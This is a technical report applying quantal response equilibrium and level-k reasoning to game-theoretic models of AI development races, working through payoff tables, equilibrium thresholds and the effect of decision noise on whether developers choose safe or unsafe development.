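# Quantal Response and Level-k Reasoning in AI Race Models: What Changes When Nash Equilibrium Is Dropped

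## AI races as games, and what Nash equilibrium assumes

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which developers, who may be companies or states, trade safety against speed or against their chance of winning. Researchers use these models to study when competition leads developers to drop precautions they would all rather keep, and what might prevent it. Most of the models rely on Nash equilibrium, a solution method which assumes that every player always picks its best option and correctly predicts what the others will do. People in laboratory games often do neither, so game theorists also use two well-established alternatives: quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors, and level-k models, in which players reason only a few steps ahead and so may misjudge each other.

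### Players, choices and payoffs

To describe an AI race as a game, a modeller names the players, lists each player's choices, and assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that combines whatever the player cares about, such as profit, military advantage or the chance of a disaster. The simplest races have two players, who each choose between Safe (slower development with precautions) and Unsafe (faster development without them). Such a game has four possible outcomes and can be written as a table with four cells.

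A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' actual choices, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who went to the other shop would drink coffee alone.

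### A race with numbers

The example used most often in the rest of this report is a race that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed for human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two companies compete over a number of rounds. In each round, a company chooses Safe and moves one step forward, or Unsafe and moves one and a half. The companies split a market worth 4 points per round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company spends 1 point on precautions. Two Safe companies each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 point per round, and two Unsafe companies each earn 2. If one company is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe company earns 0.6 and the Unsafe company earns 2.4.

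The race lasts at least five rounds. It ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. When the race ends, the company that has gone further wins a prize of 100 points, and tied companies split it.

A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback from unsafe development that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, so it equals p for a company that chose Unsafe in every round. The losing company faces no setback and gains nothing if the winner has one.

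Now suppose that each company commits at the start to being Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The expected payoffs follow directly:

- Two Safe companies tie. Each gets half the prize and nine rounds at 1 point: 50 + 9 = 59.
- A Safe company facing an Unsafe one loses the race and keeps nine rounds at 0.6: 5.4.
- An Unsafe company facing a Safe one wins 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, and keeps it with probability 1 − p.
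- Two Unsafe companies tie at 50 + 18 = 68 each, which each keeps with probability 1 − p.

| Own choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

The equilibria depend on a company's best choice against each type of rival. Against a Safe rival, Safe is better when 59 exceeds 121.6(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe is better when 5.4 exceeds 68(1 − p), which requires p above 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921. The thresholds are far apart because a Safe company gets 59 points against a Safe rival but only 5.4 against an Unsafe one, to which it loses the race. With so little to lose by switching to Unsafe, it does better by staying Safe only when the risk is very high.

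Below 0.515, Unsafe is the best response whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play Unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, the best response is to match the rival, so both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. Above 0.921, Safe is the best response whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han derive the same zones. The table below gives figures for each zone, calculated here from their payoffs. The payoffs for Safe are 59 and 5.4 throughout.

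| Maximum risk p | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Equilibria (both players) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Safe; Unsafe | Coordination race |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Safe | Harmony |

At p = 0.3 the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being Unsafe whether the other is Safe (85.1 against 59) or Unsafe (47.6 against 5.4), but both would earn more if both were Safe (59 each) than if both were Unsafe (47.6 each). At p = 0.1, two Unsafe companies earn more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it ends at p = 0.132, where the payoff to each company when both are Unsafe, 68(1 − p), falls to 59.

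At p = 0.6 the companies are in a coordination race, where each does best by matching its rival's choice of Safe or Unsafe. Against a Safe rival, a company gets 59 from Safe and 48.6 from Unsafe, so its only reason to choose Unsafe is doubt that the rival will choose Safe. Many authors call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

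The thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921 hold only for companies that commit in advance to always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. Real competitors watch each other, so Fernández Domingos and Han also analyse two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When these are added, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they study (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), because a company that plays Unsafe once and then copies its Safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at almost no risk. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium is the copying strategy that opens with Safe. The version with two committed strategies is less realistic, but it is a useful test case because it is small enough to solve by hand under any theory of behaviour.

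### What decides the type of race

Researchers disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the dispute is about how large the danger is and whom it affects. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the policy research institute RAND, models two countries that each choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

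Accelerating raises a country's expected payoff from the race by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever the other country does. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating also makes the country bear the loss c. When g is larger than c, the country accelerates anyway and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and the game is a coordination race. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c regardless, so accelerating adds no further loss. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium in this model however severe the catastrophe. In the race between companies, by contrast, a high enough risk p removes the Unsafe equilibrium, because a company that stays Safe avoids the setback even when its rival plays Unsafe.

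An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, draws a similar distinction based on the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when this probability is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. The threshold depends on how bad losing control would be compared with the value of winning. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a probability of 10 percent. The essay concludes that a treaty is therefore feasible in the game-theoretic sense, though verification and assurance remain hard.

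Roussel and colleagues let one state start ahead and find four patterns. Both states pause if a catastrophe would do enough harm, and both race if the harm would be small enough. A "Trust" world, which is a coordination race, lies between these two. In the fourth pattern, the leader prefers to pause, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

### Chicken: when one developer should give way

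An equilibrium between identical players can also have one side hold back while the other races. The standard case is chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes chicken as designed to model catastrophic mutual actions, which is why it suits some AI races. The payoffs below are made up for illustration.

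| Own choice | Rival is Safe | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4.5 | 0 |

A developer does better by racing if its rival plays Safe (4.5 versus 3) and by playing Safe if its rival races (1 versus 0). The best response is always the opposite of the other player's choice. That gives two mirror-image equilibria in which one developer races and the other plays Safe.

The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Players are willing to randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff. Let q be the probability that the rival is Safe. The expected payoff is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q from being Safe and 4.5q from racing. These are equal when 1 = 2.5q, so q = 0.4. If each developer is Safe with probability 0.4, neither can gain by doing anything else. Both race with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36,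 and each expects a payoff of 1.8, well below the 3 each would get if both were Safe.

The RAND model cannot produce a game of chicken, because it assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger to that created by the first. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. Suppose instead that a second accelerator adds a further cost d for both countries. The race then becomes chicken when c is smaller than g and d is larger than g, as calculated here from their payoffs. Accelerating is worth the risk for a country if the other holds back, but not if the other accelerates too. The type of game may therefore depend on how the danger grows with the number of developers who cut corners, as well as on how bad a catastrophe would be. There is little evidence about how the danger grows.

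### Several equilibria and no prediction

Nash equilibrium gives a definite forecast in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a coordination race. At p = 0.6, the coordination race has one equilibrium where both companies are Safe and another where both are Unsafe, and anyone consulting the model would want to tell these outcomes apart. The same is true for p from 0.515 to 0.921, about two fifths of its possible range. If a regulator used liability rules to raise the private risk from 0.55 to 0.90, the Nash analysis would still allow the same outcomes. In chicken, the payoffs do not determine which of two identical developers should yield. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will do.

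*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three zones in a more elaborate model, where firms adjust their speed continuously. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when risk is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when risk is high.

Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing among equilibria. One rule picks the equilibrium that everybody prefers. In the company race at p = 0.6, that is mutual Safe, which gives each company 59, compared with 27.2 under mutual Unsafe. Another rule picks the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric coordination game with two choices, this is the equilibrium whose choice does better against a rival equally likely to do either. ("Risk" here means uncertainty about the rival, not the danger of the technology.) At p = 0.6, Safe earns an average of (59 + 5.4)/2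 = 32.2 against such a rival, while Unsafe earns (48.64 + 27.2)/2 = 37.9. Mutual Unsafe is therefore risk-dominant, even though both companies do better under mutual Safe.

Risk dominance can also be expressed as how confident a company must be that its rival is Safe. Let q again be the probability that the rival is Safe. At p = 0.6, Safe is the better choice only when 59q + 5.4(1 − q) exceeds 48.64q + 27.2(1 − q), so the company must be about 68 percent sure (q above 0.678). The required confidence falls as p rises, and it reaches one half at p = 0.660, calculated here by setting 59 + 5.4 equal to 189.6(1 − p). From there up to p = 0.921, Safe is the risk-dominant choice, even though mutual Unsafe is still an equilibrium. In chicken, risk dominance can't select between the two equilibria with one racer, because they differ only in which company races.

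The AI race literature already uses risk dominance. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) study a forerunner of the company race in which Unsafe developers move s times as fast as Safe ones. When the final prize is much larger than everything earned along the way, two Safe developers do better than two Unsafe ones once the disaster probability passes 1 − 1/s, but Safe becomes risk-dominant only above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, safety is better for all when the disaster probability is between 0.33 and 0.78, yet unsafe development is expected to spread. They see a need for regulation to enforce precautions in this range. Developers in their model copy competitors who are doing well rather than working out an equilibrium, and in a large, evenly mixed population this tends to favour the risk-dominant choice.

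That argument from copying is much weaker when two or three laboratories decide only once. A laboratory might just as easily follow the rule that favours the better outcome, particularly if it can talk to its rival first. Nash equilibrium provides no basis for choosing between the two rules, so the choice has to rest on an account of how players form expectations or make mistakes.

### The two assumptions

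Nash equilibrium assumes both that players choose best responses without error and that their expectations about each other are correct, a condition called mutual consistency. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) separates these two assumptions.

Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose without error, so they always take the better option, however small its advantage. At p = 0.51, a company facing a Safe rival earns 59.6 by being Unsafe and 59 by being Safe. At p = 0.52, being Unsafe earns 58.4 and being Safe still earns 59, and this small change creates a safe equilibrium where there was none. Real companies would have to estimate p, and could hardly tell 0.51 from 0.52. If the rival is Unsafe, a company at p = 0.52 earns 32.6 by being Unsafe and 5.4 by being Safe, yet Nash equilibrium treats this large difference exactly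 like the difference of 0.6 when the rival is Safe. Quantal response equilibrium drops the assumption of error-free choice. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, and make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. The model still assumes mutual consistency, so each player correctly anticipates how often the other will err.

Assuming that players have correct expectations is a stronger demand than it may seem. Players who have met the same situation many times can learn what others do, and players who trust each other can agree on what to do. But in the basic RAND model, two countries choose once and simultaneously, so they would have to reach correct expectations by reasoning alone. What one country should do depends on what it expects of the other, whose choice depends on what it expects of the first, and so on without end. Level-k models avoid this endless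 reasoning by starting from a level-0 player, who does not think about others at all and is often represented as choosing at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0, a level-2 player best responds to level-1, and so on. Every player above level-0 chooses without error given its belief, but the belief may be false.

How much each assumption matters depends on the type of race. In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.3, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, so a company with quite mistaken expectations would still make the Nash choice, and only errors in choosing can change the outcome. In a coordination race or in chicken, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. At p = 0.6, a company that believes its rival has a 60 percent chance of choosing Safe will choose Unsafe, even if the rival was going to choose Safe.

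As of December 2026, no published paper appears to have solved an AI race model with quantal response equilibrium or level-k reasoning. The closest work is *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which firms doubt whether their rival is rational, and Fernández Domingos and Han's model of imitation, which includes random noise. Language models have since played Fernández Domingos and Han's race as well, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Predictions for AI races under either concept therefore have to be calculated from payoffs published for other purposes.

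## Quantal response: choosing the better option more often, but not always

Psychologists used to ask people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) recounts that people seldom erred when the difference was large but did little better than guess when it was tiny. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied this pattern to games, replacing brightness or loudness with expected payoff, and called the result quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

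### The logit formula

Let D be a company's expected payoff from Safe minus its expected payoff from Unsafe. In the most common version of QRE, which economists call logit, the company chooses Safe with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λD)),

where e is about 2.718 and λ, the precision, is zero or more. If the two options are worth the same, D is zero and the probability is one half. It is also one half when λ is zero, however large D may be. As λ rises, the company picks the better option more and more reliably, and at infinity it never errs. The formula is easier to grasp as odds: at λ = 0.03, every 23 points of advantage double the odds in favour of an option. With more than two options, the probability of each one is e^(λ × its expected payoff), divided by the sum of that expression over all the options.

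D depends on what the rival will do, and the rival errs too. QRE requires each company to expect the rival's true error rate. If two identical companies each choose Safe with probability q, then q must solve

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD(q))).

Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point because putting it into the right-hand side gives q back. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one quantal response equilibrium, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors disappear.

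The assumption that players expect the true error rate is still a strong one. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, asked laboratory participants what they expected others to do, and the answers contradicted the assumption in every game reported.

### The dilemma at p = 0.3

In the company race at p = 0.3, Safe earns 59q + 5.4(1 − q) and Unsafe earns 85.12q + 47.6(1 − q), so the advantage of Safe is

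D(q) = 16.08q − 42.2.

This is negative for every q, ranging from −42.2 against a rival who is certain to be Unsafe to −26.1 against one who is certain to be Safe.

With λ = 0.03, a value picked only for illustration, a company that expects its rival to choose Safe half the time (q = 0.5) faces D = −34.2 and chooses Safe with probability 26.4 percent. But a rival with the same λ would not choose Safe half the time, so the expectation was wrong. If the company expects 26.4 percent instead, its own probability of choosing Safe falls to 24.3 percent, and after another round or two of this adjustment it settles at about 24 percent. The table gives the equilibrium for several values of λ, calculated here from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs.

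| Precision λ (per point) | Each company is Safe | Both are Safe | Both are Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.03 | 24% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 1% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 97% |

There is only one equilibrium at each λ, and in it the companies never choose Safe more than half the time. Noise therefore makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. Noise also has little effect on the companies' earnings. At λ = 0.03, each company expects 47.4 points, compared with 47.6 when both always choose Unsafe, because a company gains almost as much from its rival's errors as it loses from its own.

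The response to risk changes more. Under Nash equilibrium, both companies choose Unsafe for all p between 0 and 0.515. Under QRE with λ = 0.03, the probability of Safe is 16 percent at p = 0.1, 24 percent at p = 0.3 and 36 percent at p = 0.5. Safe is still the worse choice at these levels, but the payoff lost by choosing it shrinks as the risk grows. A liability rule that raised the private risk from 0.1 to 0.5 would have no effect in the Nash analysis but would more than double the probability of Safe under QRE.

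Correctly expecting the rival's errors matters little here. A company that was sure of facing an Unsafe rival would choose Safe 22 percent of the time instead of 24. In other games, this expectation accounts for most of the departure from Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe an experiment in which two sellers each set a price between 60 and 160 and the cheaper one sells more. Each wants to undercut the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is 60. When the higher-priced seller still sold 80 percent as much as the cheaper one, prices averaged 121. QRE predicted 128, using a λ estimated earlier from a different game. When the higher-priced seller sold only 20 percent as much, prices averaged just under 70, and QRE predicted 78. A seller who expects some high prices loses less by charging a high price, which makes high prices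 even more common.

### λ has units

The formula depends only on the product of λ and the payoff difference, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only if the payoff units are known. Fernández Domingos and Han paid participants £2 for every 100 points, so a λ of 0.03 per point equals 1.5 per pound.

A value of λ that suits one game can be badly wrong for another with larger payoff differences. Goeree and colleagues' 2018 primer uses λ = 0.4 for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 10. This gives a cooperation rate of about 22 percent, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the original experiment. With the same λ in the company race at p = 0.3, each company is Safe about once in 20 million races. Behaviour in the two games is similar when λ times the payoff difference is similar. That product is about −1.3 in the prisoner's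 dilemma and −1.15 in the race at λ = 0.03.

The difficulty is greater for real developers. Suppose the 100-point prize stands for £100 billion. If precision stays at 1.5 per pound, no company will ever make a noticeable error. If it stays at 0.03 per point, a company has a one in four chance of giving up £38 billion. Some evidence suggests that precision per pound falls as stakes rise. The 2005 paper by Goeree and colleagues cites an experiment in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

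One response is to let choice depend on the ratio of payoffs instead of the difference. Under a rule that goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the probability of choosing Safe is its expected payoff raised to the power λ, divided by the sum of both options' expected payoffs, each raised to the same power. With λ = 1, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of Safe in the dilemma, whether payoffs are measured in points, pounds or billions. But it doesn't work when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. Models of races between states often subtract a large loss for a catastrophe, so their payoffs can easily fall below zero. A modeller would then have to add a constant to make them positive, and the forecast would depend on which constant they chose.

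### Mistakes or private reasons

The errors in QRE can be read as real mistakes: a company misjudges p, overestimates the market or fails to carry out its decision. The same formula also describes companies that make no mistakes but have reasons that neither their rival nor an outside analyst can see, such as a founder's convictions or a director's fear of being sued. We can represent these reasons by adding a random amount to the payoff of each option and assuming the company picks the option with the higher total. If the amounts are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the extreme-value distribution, the logit formula follows exactly.

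On this reading, QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, in which each player knows its own payoffs but only the probability distribution of its rival's. John Harsanyi used the same approach in 1973 to explain why players might seem to randomise. He let the private part of each player's payoffs shrink towards zero, whereas QRE keeps it at a definite size.

At λ = 0.03, the effect of private reasons on the comparison between Safe and Unsafe must have a standard deviation of about 60 points, more than half the prize. A company chooses Safe in the dilemma when its private reasons for doing so outweigh a loss of 38 points.

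The two readings give identical predictions for a single simultaneous choice, but different predictions for what happens afterwards. Better information can correct a mistake, but it doesn't remove a private reason. If that reason lasts, the same company will choose Safe again next time, and its rival can learn to expect it.

### Which results depend on the formula

The logit formula is convenient, but nobody has a strong reason to believe it holds exactly for companies or states. Goeree and colleagues (in the 2005 paper) therefore asked which results survive without it. They call a QRE regular if the choice probabilities meet four conditions:

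- every option has some chance of being chosen (interiority)
- the probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change (continuity)
- an option becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises (responsiveness)
- an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff (monotonicity).

Monotonicity alone keeps Safe below one half in the dilemma, but the 24 percent figure depends on the logit formula. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without some such conditions, the theory can fit any behaviour.

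Monotonicity can fail in plausible cases. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the private amounts attached to the worst option vary much more than those attached to the other two. The player then picks the worst option far more often than the middle one, because only the worst is ever likely to look better than the best. The private amounts attached to a pause in AI development might also vary widely, because there is little precedent for one.

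Quantal response has another weakness even when all four conditions hold. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) shows that listing the same option twice changes the prediction. In the dilemma at λ = 0.03, suppose the modeller splits Unsafe into "skip the testing" and "skip the security work", with identical payoffs. The probability of Safe falls from 24 to 13 percent. Splitting Safe in two instead raises it to 41 percent. Hilbe proves that any method has this problem if its predictions vary smoothly with payoffs and it never gives the top rank to a dominated option (one that is worse whatever the others do). He concludes that such methods suit laboratory games, where the experimenter has fixed the options, better than theoretical models, where nobody knows the right list of options. AI race models are theoretical models, and their two-option tables are a modeller's simplification.

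### Races in which one developer moves first

Real developers see some of what their rivals have done. In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games played in sequence. Their version, agent quantal response equilibrium, treats each decision as made by a separate, error-prone agent. We start with the last decision, calculate how often each option would be chosen, and use those probabilities to work out what earlier decisions are worth.

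Suppose one company in the dilemma commits first and the other sees its choice. With λ = 0.03, the second company chooses Safe 31 percent of the time after a Safe move and 22 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. The first company takes this into account and chooses Safe 27 percent of the time, slightly more than when both choose at once. Nash reasoning gives zero for all three figures.

The best-known test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass it on. By standard backward reasoning from the last move, the first player should take at once. In the four-move experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, only 7 percent did so, and the share who took rose at each move, reaching 75 percent at the last. A version of QRE with a single fitted λ gives 16 percent at the first move and 69 percent at the last. The fit is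 rough, but the mechanism is clear. Passing is worthwhile if the other player may well pass at the next move.

With this extension, the modeller must also decide where the errors occur. The 24 percent in the dilemma applies to companies that choose a policy once for the whole race. If they decided again in every round, nearly every company would have both safe and unsafe rounds, and the payoffs in the table would no longer apply.

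### Noise that is not quantal response

Many AI race models already contain randomness, and some of them use the very same S-shaped formula for a different purpose.

Game theorists have long tested equilibria with trembling-hand errors, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. Each player may choose any option by mistake with some tiny probability, and an equilibrium passes if its choices remain best as that probability shrinks to zero. In the basic version, a mistake is equally likely no matter how much payoff it loses. A company with a 5 percent tremble chooses Safe 5 percent of the time at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, where QRE gave 16 and 36 percent. Goeree and García-Pola argue that assuming such tiny errors is too restrictive, because experiments usually show sizeable departures from Nash equilibrium.

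The winner of the race can also be random. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states choose without error, but a state with a capability lead of Δ over an equally cautious rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With two equally capable states, σ = 0.1, and a winner-take-all prize, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. It will race if losing control of the AI would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pause if it would be worse. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers this threshold to about 0.76 (calculated here from their formula), so more uncertainty about the contest makes a pause easier to sustain. Lowering λ would instead make the change from racing to pausing more gradual.

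In evolutionary race models, the noise is in how developers imitate each other. Han and colleagues published one such model in 2020, and Cimpeanu and colleagues and Fernández Domingos and Han derived others from it. A developer compares its earnings with another's and copies that developer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × the earnings gap)). The parameter β resembles λ, but developers in these models don't form expectations about their rivals. At β = 0 developers copy each other at random, so a population with no Safe members stays that way unless somebody tries Safe by chance, whereas at λ = 0 half of all developers are Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han got their best fit to human players with β = 0.01 and a 5 percent rate of random experimentation. Because the noise is divided between those two numbers, neither can substitute for λ.

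Finally, a developer may not know how advanced its rival is. It can still choose the best option given what it believes. A good intelligence report would remove this uncertainty, but it would not help a company that knows the facts and miscalculates. Roussel and colleagues leave this kind of uncertainty out of their model, but they expect that more of it would widen the conditions under which a moratorium is stable.

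### Do large organisations choose at random?

The main objection to using QRE for AI races is that laboratories and governments decide more carefully than participants in an online experiment, who have two minutes to click a button. A decision to drop safety work may go through executives, lawyers and a board, all of whom can check the calculations and would surely notice if Unsafe were worth 38 points more.

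Review removes only some mistakes. Three reviewers who each wrongly prefer Safe 24 percent of the time, independently, and decide by majority would choose it about 15 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty estimate of the risk, the figure stays at 24. Heavily guarded systems also fail. Palfrey's example, in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Limitations of Game Theory*, is nuclear deterrence, where the protections against an unauthorised launch might not all work. However, that example fits the logit formula rather badly. The formula makes errors rarer the greater the loss they cause, so an accidental nuclear launch would be almost impossible. The chance that a safeguard breaks does not depend on the stakes, so this kind of failure is more like a tremble.

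The more convincing reply is the private-reasons reading, in which organisations choose carefully and only look random to outsiders who can't see everything they care about. Roussel and colleagues concede that states are not single actors, since a governing party facing an election every four years may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A choice that looks like an error when judged by national payoffs may be correct for the people who made it.

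This reply requires the private reasons to be very large, as the 60 points showed. They must also be independent between rivals and favour neither option on average, and both conditions are doubtful for laboratories that read the same research and answer to similar investors. If all of them privately valued speed by an extra 20 points, the probability of Safe in the dilemma would drop from 24 to 14 percent, with λ still at 0.03. An analyst who kept the original payoffs would estimate λ at 0.045 and wrongly attribute the drop to more careful decision-making rather than a shared taste for speed.

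## What noisy choice does to races with a safe and an unsafe equilibrium

A rival's errors can change which choice is better in a coordination race, though they hardly mattered in the dilemma at p = 0.3. At p = 0.6, a company should choose Safe only if it is at least 67.8 percent sure that its rival will do the same, and it can't be that sure if the rival errs too often.

### How errors can remove the safe equilibrium

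At p = 0.6, the advantage of Safe over Unsafe is

D(q) = 32.16q − 21.8,

where q is again the probability that the rival is Safe. Suppose both companies have a precision of λ = 0.2, so that they pick an option worth 10 points more about 88 percent of the time. A company that was certain of a Safe rival would see an advantage of 10.4 points and choose Safe 89 percent of the time. But its rival has the same precision, so the company should expect 89 percent instead of 100, and that lowers its own figure to 79 percent. Expecting 79 percent lowers it to 68, where Safe has almost no advantage left. Further rounds of adjustment give 50, 24 and 6 percent, and the process settles at 1.4. Mutual Safe is a Nash equilibrium of this race, but at this precision it unravels completely.

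At λ = 0.4, the same process stops almost at once, with both companies Safe 98 percent of the time. To find the dividing line, we can rearrange the logit formula to show how precise the companies must be to sustain a given q:

λ = ln(q / (1 − q)) / (32.16q − 21.8).

Sustaining 80 percent requires a λ of 0.353, and sustaining 95 percent requires 0.336. The lowest value for any q above 67.8 percent is 0.306, at q = 0.885. At that point, the S-shaped logit response curve just touches the line where a company's behaviour matches its rival's expectation. At lower precision, the two no longer meet in the safe region, so the safe equilibrium exists only if λ is at least 0.306. This threshold is calculated here from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs. A company with that precision picks the better of two options about 96 percent of the time when they differ by 10 points.

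The unsafe equilibrium has no such threshold at p = 0.6. It is the only equilibrium below λ = 0.306, although the companies are still often Safe when precision is low. Each is Safe 44 percent of the time at λ = 0.03, 16 percent at 0.1 and 0.15 percent at 0.3. Above 0.306, there are three equilibria. At λ = 0.4, each company may be Safe with probability 98 percent, 77 percent or 0.02 percent. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because expecting slightly more safety from the other company makes each company safer still, and expecting slightly less makes it less safe.

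### Why the unsafe equilibrium disappears at high risk

At p = 0.9, the advantage of Safe is D(q) = 48.24q − 1.4. Against a rival certain to be Unsafe, a company earns 6.8 from Unsafe and 5.4 from Safe, but a 3 percent chance that the rival will be Safe is enough to make Safe the better choice. Any realistic amount of error produces such a chance, so the unsafe equilibrium disappears in the same way as the safe one did at p = 0.6. It exists only if λ exceeds 4.56, which means that a company choosing between two options that differ by one point picks the better one 99 times out of 100. At lower precision there is only one equilibrium, in which each company is Safe 74 percent of the time at λ = 0.03 and 99 percent at λ = 0.1.

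Repeating the calculation for other values of p shows how errors narrow the range in which the race has two stable outcomes.

| Precision λ (per point) | Risk p at which both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium exist |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.627 to 0.709 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 to 0.802 |
| 1 | 0.551 to 0.850 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.515 to 0.921 |

If λ is below about 0.113, the race has a single equilibrium at every level of risk, and the probability of choosing Safe rises smoothly with p. The liability rule that raises the private risk from 0.55 to 0.90 leaves the same two outcomes in the Nash analysis, but at λ = 0.03 it raises each company's probability of choosing Safe from 40 to 74 percent.

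Errors also matter in the RAND model of two countries. Mutual acceleration is a Nash equilibrium there however far the shared loss c exceeds the gain g from accelerating, but that result depends on nearly perfect choice. If the rival holds back with probability q, restraint has an advantage of cq − g. When c is ten times g, restraint becomes worthwhile once the rival holds back by mistake one time in ten. By this report's calculation, mutual acceleration survives at that ratio only if countries choose an option worth g more at least 99.2 percent of the time. When c is a hundred times g, the threshold rises to about 99.95 percent.

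### The path from random choice

When λ is high enough for two stable outcomes, quantal response needs an extra rule to choose between them, just as Nash equilibrium does. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed starting at λ = 0, where the only equilibrium makes every option equally likely, and following that equilibrium as λ rises. In almost every game, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. Game theorists call the path the principal branch, and Gambit, a standard game theory software package, can trace it numerically.

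The path can also be read as a description of learning, in which players new to a game choose almost at random and become more precise as they learn what each option is worth. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, notes that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment, though they vary a good deal between experiments.

In a symmetric game with two choices, we can find where the path ends without a computer. At p = 0.6, Safe is worth 5.7 points less than Unsafe against a rival who chooses at random. As soon as λ rises above zero, each company therefore chooses Safe less than half the time, which makes Safe still less attractive to the other. The probability of Safe can't return to one half at any higher λ, because the two options would then have to be worth the same, and Unsafe is worth more against a rival who chooses Safe half the time. The path therefore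 ends at mutual Unsafe. When Safe does better against a random rival, the path ends at mutual Safe by the same argument.

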